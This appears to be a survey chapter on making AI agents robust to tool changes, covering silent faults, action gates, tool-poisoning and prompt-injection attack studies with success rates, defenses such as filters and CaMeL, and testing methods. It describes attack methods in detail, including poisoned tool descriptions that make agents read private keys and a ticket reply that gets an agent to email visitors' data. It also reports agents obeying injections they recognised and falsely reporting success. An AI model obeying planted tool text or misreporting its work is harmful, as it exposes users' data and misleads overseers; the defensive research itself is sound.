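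A harness that repaired failed counts by calculating them another way worked well on the original faults, with 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. On the 216 tasks with new faults, however, it returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified, so a user would have no reason to doubt those 49.

Having the harness send every call twice works for faults that pass quickly. On ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, the open-weight models completed 60.4% of tasks with a one-time silent fault this way, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But this also repeated bookings, payments and messages, an average of 2.36 times per run, so it is safe only for tools that change nothing.

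The count check sent an average of 5.2 extra queries for each filtered query. Runs with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens. On a service that charges for or limits calls, the extra queries could matter more than the delay.

Not every tool has a suitable invariant either. The researchers examined the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public APIs. Besides the check of parameter names, they found an exact check for 61 of the operations. All 43 search and list operations had one, but only 5 of the 16 that fetch a record by its identifier did. The count invariant suited 25 operations. It would not suit the museum's original tool, which cannot exclude a period, so a harness would have to use a different value for the period and see whether the count changed.

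### Gates for actions that break the rules

A harness can also check an agent's action before the agent takes it. Suppose an airline forbids cancelling certain tickets, but its cancellation tool accepts any valid booking number. If an agent cancels one of these tickets, the tool does what the agent asked and reports success, even though the cancellation breaks the airline's rules.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied agent failures in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change a simulated database. In 78% of the failures observed on airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the database ended in the wrong state without any tool error.

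Their remedy is a deterministic gate, a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It uses no language model, so it gives the same verdict every time. Four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the researchers repeated the test with new random seeds, the gain was nearly the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

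In one task, the customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Older OpenAI models with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, because the cancellation gate read the booking instead of relying on what the customer said. Without the gates, they succeeded in at most one of 16 attempts.

Writing a good gate is harder than the overall gain suggests. The researchers compared each rejection with a reference solution. The cancellation gate, which produced most of the gain, was right in all 161 of its rejections. The gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of 42, so it mostly blocked calls that the agent needed to make. The researchers chose the gates using the same tasks they tested them on, so the benefit might be smaller on new tasks.

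Gates add little when a tool enforces its own rules. In the retail part of the benchmark, where a forbidden cancellation already produces an error, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 with them. An airline that controls its own cancellation tool would do better to put the rule in the tool, where it applies to every caller.

### Enforcing the right condition

A gate can also be too strict. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed its quality checks, but somebody edits the dataset's record before the agent publishes it. Publication is still safe if the edit adds a note for an auditor, but not if it records a failed quality check. A gate that blocks publication whenever the record's version number has changed would block it in both cases.

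*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such gates on a real database with scripted actions. The version gate blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a change, and a gate that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of them. A gate that checked the action's actual conditions in the same step as the write blocked none. None of the three allowed a write that was unsafe under the conditions the researchers had declared. But when the researchers added five hazards that those conditions did not cover, the condition-checking gate missed all five.

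The study also shows why a harness should keep its own record of what the agent has read. When the version gate relied on the version number that a language model wrote in its call, it let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. When the gate used the harness's own record instead, it let no unsafe writes through.

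### When the agent has to continue

Blocking a bad action does not complete the task. In one of the airline tasks, the same gate kept blocking GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such safeguards, identifies this as a basic tension, since a system can block every unsafe action it recognises and still not ensure that the task ends safely.

Checking only at the end avoids interrupting the agent, but may come too late. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, had each agent's own model review the last few messages of a retail session before the harness accepted the result. This check rejected 61% of the incorrect sessions and 17% of the correct ones. By then, the agent might already have issued a refund or cancelled an order, which the rejection did not undo.

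*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking with a plan. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan with branches for different tool results, and software tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. During the task, a monitor blocks forbidden calls, and the agent can consult the plan for another way forward. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks, but only 52% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 88%, all without a violation. The average cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

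The monitor enforces the same formal rules that the researchers used to count violations, which makes the absence of violations less impressive. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence that a plan helps, although the experiment did not test the same monitor without a plan. Soteria also relies on an accurate formal description of each tool. It stops the task if a result contradicts the description, but it would not detect a change that the description does not cover.

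The best evidence for leaving the decision to the model comes from the August 2026 study *Outcome Monitors*. Its software learns simple regularities from normal tool results, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks one, the agent still receives the result, with a warning and a list of other tools it could use. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain seems to come from the list of tools. In a separate test, a warning alone did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points.

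A learned regularity can be wrong, which is a good reason not to enforce it. On 114 runs without a fault, false alarms turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. If the software had withheld the results it wrongly flagged, the agents would also have lost good data. This is also why SilentGuard responds to a failed learned check with only a warning.

Checks based on learned regularities also miss many faults. *Outcome Monitors* detected about 46% of faults drawn from a catalogue of real incidents instead of the benchmark, and only 6 of the 27 that altered plausible text. In the SilentGuard experiment, the same method left 72.2% of counts wrong because a wrong count rarely looks unusual. Letting the harness block on the method's warnings only lowered this to 70.9%, so the weakness there was a lack of evidence rather than the model's freedom to decide how to act on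 the warnings.

A list of other tools helps most when one of them can clearly do the same job. In the counting tasks, a warning that named tools to try next reduced wrong answers to 37.2%, but only 9.8% of answers were correct. The repairing harness got 57.3% right on the same faults, so the agents often missed a correct count that they could have obtained.

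## Attack tests: instructions planted in tool descriptions and results

The safeguards described so far deal with tools that return wrong results by accident, but an attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description or results. Researchers test this by planting instructions themselves and counting how often the agent follows them. In tests from 2026, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the kind of attack and the number of attempts.

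### Why tool text is a security boundary

If a record in the museum's catalogue contains the sentence "Email this list to the following address", a conventional program stores or displays it, but a model reads it in the same stretch of text as the user's question and the tool definitions, and may take it as a request. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this confusion to tools and data having similar formats in the model's context. *MCPGuard* adds that harnesses do not isolate one tool's text from another's. A description on one server can therefore change how an agent uses a tool on a different server.

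Many instructions in tool text are useful, so telling the model to ignore them all would not work. A description may explain that a search needs a code from a second tool, and in Xu and Wu's experiments agents often recovered from errors by following suggestions in harmless error messages. An attacker can write instructions in exactly the same form as these useful ones.

Tool poisoning puts the instruction in a tool's description or schema. The harness loads this text before any call, so the instruction can affect every task in the session, even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The attacker has to publish a server that the user installs, or alter one that the user has already approved (a rug pull).

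An instruction planted in a tool's results takes effect only after the agent calls the tool and reads the web page, email or database record that contains it. The attack doesn't require a malicious tool or publisher, because the attacker only has to write somewhere that the tool reads.

### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning, *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, added a poisoned tool to a server's list, and gave the agent an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the agent used one of the legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. For example, a user might ask the agent to create a file, and the agent would first read the user's private login key because the attacker had labelled this a security check in the poisoned tool's description.

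Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The success rate was 72.8% against o1-mini, 70.9% against DeepSeek-R1, 61.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 34.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. These figures are out of date, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier.

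The most successful attacks changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They worked in 46.7% of cases, while the two kinds that required an unrelated call worked in 36.7% and 26.7%. A changed argument is probably harder to notice because the agent is still using the right tool for the user's task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. But among the reasoning versions of Qwen3, the rate did not rise steadily with size. It was 41.8% with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% with 14 billion, 58.5% with 32 billion and 50.6% with 235 billion.

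*MCPTox* also took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark whose attacks arrive in tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. These texts succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 0.1% of cases with reasoning and never without it. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low success rate. A tool result is the newest text in the conversation, while a description is one of many that the model read at the start. The InjecAgent texts also contain only a command, whereas the *MCPTox* descriptions specify when to carry it out and include an excuse for it.

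The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations, though adding a condition and an excuse to the InjecAgent texts would have done so. It also used only one small model, so it shows that an attack written for tool results may fail in a tool description, but not that planted instructions are generally less effective in descriptions.

### Poisoned descriptions in July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested newer models and let the agents' tool calls run. They combined 18 models with 12 configurations, which were 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building harnesses) and OpenAI's plain API. Each agent had a benign server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Most of the 45 attacks were meant to make the agent send data to an address the researchers controlled.

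| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models resisted planted instructions far better than their predecessors did, so more capable models are no longer necessarily more vulnerable. But Mistral's newer model did twice as badly as its older one.

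The success rate of attacks on a model in one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in *MCPTox* and 3.6% here. The attacks and the criteria for success differed, and a model that rarely completes tool calls in a particular setup would look resistant even if it did not reject the planted instructions.

Of the 2,113 successes behind the overall rate of 22.9%, only 255 ended with the planted secret reaching the researchers' address, or 2.8% of all valid runs. In another 1,067, the agent called one of the attacker's tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever the call contained, so the true danger lies somewhere between the two rates.

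Nine of the 12 configurations had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, but the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points across those nine. None of the 12 checked tool descriptions for instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five.

### Descriptions and results tested on the same models

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) kept the harness and tools fixed and changed only the model. Two of its 25 attacks used tool descriptions to alter the user's arguments or demand an unnecessary call. Two others arrived in a tool's response or in a file the model read. The table shows success rates for five of the nine models, based on 15 trials of each attack per model.

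| Model | Description alters arguments | Description demands extra call | Tool response | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 80% | 47% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Neither place was consistently safer. The two Claude models never obeyed the instructions in the files but often made the extra call. Demanding an extra call is also a milder attack than stealing a secret, so a model may have less reason to suspect it. A language model judged many of the outcomes in *COPEX*, and a second judge agreed with it on 84.2% of the cases both scored.

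### Injection results in system cards

Some developers publish injection tests in the system cards for new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest gains in agent safety. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures from a benchmark that tests injection through outside content. The security firm Gray Swan developed the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

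| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the two academic studies above also found Claude models the hardest to attack.

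The number of attempts matters a great deal. In an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

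1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks never succeed in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk from a single-attempt figure and has to test with as many attempts as an attacker would have. An attacker who plants text on a popular website gets a new attempt each time an agent reads it.

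Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that attacks on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the share of real situations in which it is vulnerable could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Attackers also look for weak cases rather than sampling at random.

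Other developers' figures are harder to compare. A mid-2026 VentureBeat survey found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few direct attacks in the chat succeeded, but more succeeded through tools and outside content.

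### Wording that shifts the choice of tool

A tool's publisher can also influence an agent without asking it to do anything harmful. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, also titled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*). They ran each case with the tools in both orders, because position alone had a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

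The most effective single edit added a sentence saying the tool was the best for its purpose and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than 7 to 1. The small Qwen2.5-7B had a similar ratio. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1 for both models.

Some edits did not recommend the tool. When an edit claimed that the tool was "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 favoured it by more than four to one, and Qwen by less than two to one. GPT-4.1 still answered about as many questions correctly, so a user would have no reason to notice the change. But the publisher of the favoured tool would receive most of the queries and any private details in them.

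All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two generations of models on tools that web pages offer to browser agents. In five conditions that relied on the wording of a description, the average rate at which the older models called the malicious tool ranged from 0% to 74%, depending on the condition, and the newer models' average ranged from 0% to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 never called it in three of these conditions, but did so in 38% and 50% of cases in the other two. In two conditions that exploited the protocol rather than the wording, the newer models called it in an average of 94% and 100% of cases.

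### How a harmless update opens a hole

Suppose the museum's help desk has an agent that reads visitors' support tickets and can send email. Its `get_ticket` tool returns results like this:

```json
{
  "id": 4127,
  "status": "open",
  "subject": "Question about opening hours"
}
```

Visitors write only the subject, so the harness's developer adds a filter that checks `subject` for hidden instructions. Later, the help desk improves the tool so that staff can see the latest message at once:

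```json
{
  "id": 4127,
  "status": "open",
  "subject": "Question about opening hours",
  "last_reply": "The visitor's latest message appears here"
}
```

The hole opens in four steps:

1. Old programs still work and the tool's definition has not changed, so neither a compatibility test nor pinning gives a warning.
2. A visitor writes a reply addressed to the agent, asking it to send out other visitors' details.
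3. The filter checks `subject`, finds nothing wrong, and passes on the whole result.
4. The model reads `last_reply` and may send the email.

The new field does what the help desk wanted, and nobody tampered with the tool. A filter that checks every field, including unfamiliar ones, would at least inspect the reply. The harness could also remove unreviewed fields, but then the agent couldn't use `last_reply` until somebody approved it.

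### Training models to resist

Developers can train models on injection attempts and reward them for continuing with the user's task. The best evidence that this works is the difference between Claude generations. In the July 2026 test, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all stayed below 2%, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Shaikh and Montaruli consider investment in such training the most plausible cause, but they had no access to the training.

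A harness developer pays nothing extra for this protection but can get it only by choosing a resistant model. Training a model too heavily to resist planted instructions might also make it ignore legitimate advice in tool text.

The main objection is that a low failure rate doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings and training that stops the known ones may not stop the next. Recognising an attack also doesn't always prevent a model from following it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failed runs, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

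### Filtering tool text

Filters check tool text for planted instructions before the model reads it. The simplest ones search for suspicious patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli's version rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, but also 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%).

A language model can judge meaning as well as patterns. In *COPEX*, a guard model checked each tool's schema when the harness registered it and each result before the agent saw it. Across eight attacks and four models, these checks lowered the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 53.8%. Checking the user's request as well lowered it to 41.2%.

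The guard's effect varied widely by type of attack. It stopped every attack in which a tool's schema did not match its behaviour. Descriptions that altered the user's arguments succeeded in 50% of trials with the guard and 55% without it, and those that demanded an extra call succeeded in 75% with or without it. These figures are rough because each is based on 20 trials. The guard checks a result only after the tool has run, so it cannot undo anything the call has already done.

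Filters made for one product can do better. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The results for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface were less encouraging, since safeguards only lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

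Attackers can also test their text against a filter and rewrite it until it passes. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an automated method, MCP-ITP, that reached an 84.2% success rate while evading detection. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes another method, ToolHijacker, that treats writing a malicious tool description as an optimisation problem. It also cites a study in which transforming the prompt as a defence helped with some models and backfired with others. A filter therefore needs to be tested again when the model changes.

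### Separating instructions from data

With both filters and training, a single model still reads trusted and untrusted text together. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. Suppose someone on the museum's staff asks the agent to summarise ticket 4127 and email the summary to a colleague.

1. The first model sees the request and the list of tools, but no tool results. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, has it summarised, and sends the summary to the colleague.
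2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It can block a call that would send private data to an address found in untrusted text.

An instruction in `last_reply` can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step or another recipient. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injection attacks, the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

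Besides completing fewer tasks, the method needs extra model calls, and someone has to write rules about where data may go. It also works poorly for requests such as "Do whatever this ticket asks", because the first model can't write a full program without knowing what the ticket contains.

CaMeL protects against instructions in tool results, but somebody still has to vet the tool descriptions for poisoning. The first model has to read the descriptions to write the program, so a poisoned one reaches the trusted side directly.

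### Limiting what a call may do

The last defence limits the damage when the model obeys an attacker. A harness can require approval for risky calls, allow email only to certain addresses, or give each tool access only to the files it needs. *MCPGuard* describes a proposed registry that would issue single-purpose credentials only when an agent needs them.

In the July 2026 test, two frameworks stopped some attacks without inspecting tool descriptions. Agents built with AG2 fell for only 4.6% of attacks because AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required. This held for all 18 models. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it refused to load a tool whose name duplicated an existing one. Guo and colleagues also found that attacks through files succeeded more often than attacks that ran code, since agents could handle files without asking the user but usually needed approval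 to run code.

Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, because the models still wrote the malicious calls and another configuration would have sent them. A harness that stops all outgoing calls would also stop emails users want. More precise rules take effort to write and can be wrong, as the baggage gate in the airline tests usually was.

An attacker who knows the limits can also work within them. If the help desk allows its agent to email only the visitor who opened the ticket, the agent can still send other visitors' details to an attacker who opens one. To prevent this, the harness would also have to stop the agent from reading other tickets while it works on that one.

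## How to test an agent for tool changes

The museum can update its catalogue at any time, and a developer whose agent relies on it needs to find out quickly whether the agent still works. The preparation has to start before the update, because afterwards the old version may no longer be available for comparison. A full test programme has five steps:

1. Save the definition of every tool the agent sees, and the tools' responses to a fixed set of calls.
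2. Repeat those calls regularly, and compare the new definitions and responses with the saved ones.
3. Give the agent the same tasks with the old and the new version, several times each.
4. Repeat some of the tasks with deliberate tool faults.
5. After every task, check both the final state of the system and the agent's reply.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of test cases, drawn from core tasks and past failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. For an agent, the same tests should also run when a tool definition changes.

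Everything except the tool should stay fixed during a comparison. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider silently updated the model. A developer who tested the old tool on Monday and the new one on Wednesday would blame the tool. Alternating between the two versions during the same few hours makes this mistake much less likely.

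### Contract tests

A contract test calls the tool directly, without the agent, and checks that the response is still what the agent relies on. Software can generate some of these tests from the schema, a method that *MCPGuard* describes for ordinary APIs. For the catalogue, it might send a `limit` written as text and expect an error. But the schema promises very little, so the developer has to write the tests for undocumented behaviour by hand:

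| Call | Saved result | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Roman glass | 312 objects | The museum has reclassified objects, or bought some |
| Glass, with `perod` instead of `period` | 4,870 objects, as with no period | The catalogue now rejects unknown filters |
| Glass, with a `limit` of 100 | 50 records | The cap has changed |
| Roman amber | 45 records, without brooch 88, whose date is uncertain | Objects of uncertain date now count as Roman |

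The test for Roman glass will give a false alarm whenever the museum buys a Roman glass bowl. Testing an invariant avoids this, but would miss a consistent reclassification, because the invariant would still hold. Checking for one known object, such as the brooch, is a good compromise because new purchases don't affect it.

A harness can also check each call against a saved contract before sending it. *ToolContractGate* (2026) does this with versioned contracts for 12 business tools. Its service returns the HTTP success code even when the verdict is to block the call, so a harness that checked only the status code would send the blocked call without raising an error.

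Contract tests can't show how the agent will react. If `period` is renamed `era`, the test fails, although the agent may read the new schema and carry on. If the museum rewrites the tool's description, the test still passes because the responses haven't changed, but the agent may start to choose a different tool.

### Why tests with saved responses can keep passing

Calling live tools in every test is slow and may cost money, so developers often replace a tool with a mock, a small program that returns saved responses. Suppose the mock returns 312 whenever the agent asks for glass with `period` set to `roman`. After the museum renames the field to `era`, the live catalogue ignores `period` and returns 4,870. The mock still returns 312, so the test will pass until somebody updates the saved response.

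A mock may also accept a call that the real service would reject. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three API tasks in which a repaired program was supposed to log in again but reused an old login token, which the mock accepted. All three repairs passed the visible check but failed the benchmark's validator.

One solution is to use saved data for only part of a run. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, recorded an agent's run, then replayed some steps from the record and executed the others live with new code. They introduced deliberate errors into the tools' safety checks to see which tests would catch them. The partly live tests caught every error that let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that replaced every step with saved data caught none, as expected, since a test that never runs a tool can't find a fault in it. The study covered only six recorded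 failures and simulated the model's responses.

For the catalogue, the developer could send the model's recorded calls to the live service. This would show that `period` no longer works, but not whether the model would switch to `era` after reading the new schema. To find that out, the developer has to run both the model and the tool live. Tests with saved responses are still useful for checking changes to the harness, as long as the contract tests regularly compare those responses with the live tool.

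### Comparing two versions task by task

If the tool is a local package, the developer can install the old and new releases side by side. The old version of a remote tool usually disappears with the update, so the developer needs a replica of it or stored results from earlier runs. To test before a real update arrives, the developer can alter a copy of the tool, starting with the kinds of modification in *MCPEvol-Bench*.

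Suppose the agent attempts 200 tasks once with each version of the tool. It passes 160 with the old version and 148 with the new one, so its pass rate falls by 6 percentage points.

| | Passed with the new version | Failed with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the old version | 142 | 18 |
| Failed with the old version | 6 | 34 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 24 tasks whose outcome changed. If the update made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

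*p* = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.023,

where C(24, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks from 24. A loss this lopsided would therefore be unusual if the update were harmless.

The totals of 160 and 148 don't show how many tasks the update broke and how many it fixed. If it had broken 12 tasks and fixed none, the totals would be the same but *p* would be about 0.0005. With 30 broken and 18 fixed, it would be about 0.11. A test that treated the totals as results from two separate sets of tasks would give about 0.15 in every case. The totals also don't show which tasks changed, and a broken booking may matter more than six repaired searches. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly uses McNemar's test to find changes on individual tasks that an overall score doesn't show.

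Some of those 18 failures are probably due to chance, because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time without any change to the system (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Suppose that 48 of the 200 tasks are borderline, and the agent passes each of them half the time. Two runs with the old version would then differ on about 24 tasks, with roughly 12 changes in each direction. The imbalance between 18 and 6 is still evidence that the update did harm.

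To find the tasks that really broke, the developer can rerun the 18 several times with both versions. Comparing the old version with itself, as Kraishan did with fault-free runs, shows how much the results vary without an update. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, so twenty rewordings of one search shouldn't count as twenty tasks. A developer who tests 40 harmless updates and investigates every *p* below 0.05 should expect about two false alarms.

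### Success in every run

People who use an agent every day need it to succeed every time, and an average success rate doesn't measure that. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success.) If the agent has the same chance *p* of success in every run of every task, then

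pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) passes eight runs in a row (*k* = 8) only 43% of the time. The measure makes small losses easier to see. If an update lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.95, pass^8 falls from 92% to 66%.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the developer has to repeat each one rather than calculate pass^*k* from the average. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

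C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate for two runs in a row is 36/45, or 80%.

On the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, GPT-4o (a leading model at the time) succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Similarly, an agent that always solved 90% of the tasks and never solved the rest would have a pass^8 of 90%, while an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of about 43%.

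Newer models can also be inconsistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31.2% all three times. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate to separate an agent's consistency from its ability. It uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

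### Adding reworded requests and tool faults

Repeating identical runs shows how much an agent's own randomness affects its results, but users also word their requests differently and tools sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) extends pass^*k* to cover both. It defines a function *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which is an agent's pass^*k* when requests are reworded to degree ε and tools fail at level λ.

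The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light rewording replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats or reorders the conditions. Stronger rewording also adds irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the request. All versions of a request should lead to the same final state, such as a meeting at nine o'clock, so the same check works for all of them. At the higher fault level, 15–20% of tool calls result in a timeout, a rate limit, an incomplete response, a changed schema or outdated data.

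Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also reviews its failures. Gupta ran each combination of settings twice. Gemini's score fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with the stronger rewording, and GPT-4o's scores were within two points of Gemini's. With faults, ReAct's score fell by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

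The abstract gives the headline result of 96.9% as a single-run success rate, but the results section gives it as the rate at which both runs succeeded. It must be the single-run rate, which doesn't measure repeated success. Each degree of rewording had 160 runs, or 80 pairs, and 96.9% is 155 of the runs but would be 77.5 of the pairs, which is impossible.

Agents in Gupta's tests passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. Gupta also concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but this difference could easily be chance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks. The design is a useful template for a developer's own tests, but 20 tasks with two runs each are too few to show which faults matter most.

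### Checking the final state and the reply

An agent may say it has finished when it has changed nothing, or it may do the job and damage something else. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) detects both by comparing the system before and after each run. It has 224 tasks, which run on replicas of four business services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). One task is to find two copies of a file, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other.

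Let *D* be the set of changes the agent made, *E* the changes the task requires, and *F* harmless changes that the test ignores, such as new timestamps. In effect, the agent passes if

*E* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *E* ∪ *F*.

The left side means the agent made every required change, and the right side means it changed nothing else that matters. An agent that deletes the correct file but also a second one scores zero.

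Without documentation for the services, the nine models scored from 38.0 (Llama 4 Scout) to 88.1 (DeepSeek-V3.2) out of 100. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a "hub", a feature that Box had added to its API in July 2025. It tried an older feature, received empty responses and reported success. A grader that read only the final message could have marked the task as passed, but the comparison showed that the hub did not exist.

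The hub tasks also show why a test should include unfamiliar tools. Providing the documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on the 13 hub tasks but by only 3.4 on the other 35 Box tasks. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the older functions from training. A test built only on well-known APIs may therefore overestimate how well an agent will handle a new version.

*τ-bench* requires the final database to be identical to the expected one, so Pysklo and colleagues seem mistaken when they criticise it for not checking whether an agent changed unrelated data. *Agent-Diff* is more flexible because it can accept several correct outcomes, such as any event whose title contains a certain word.

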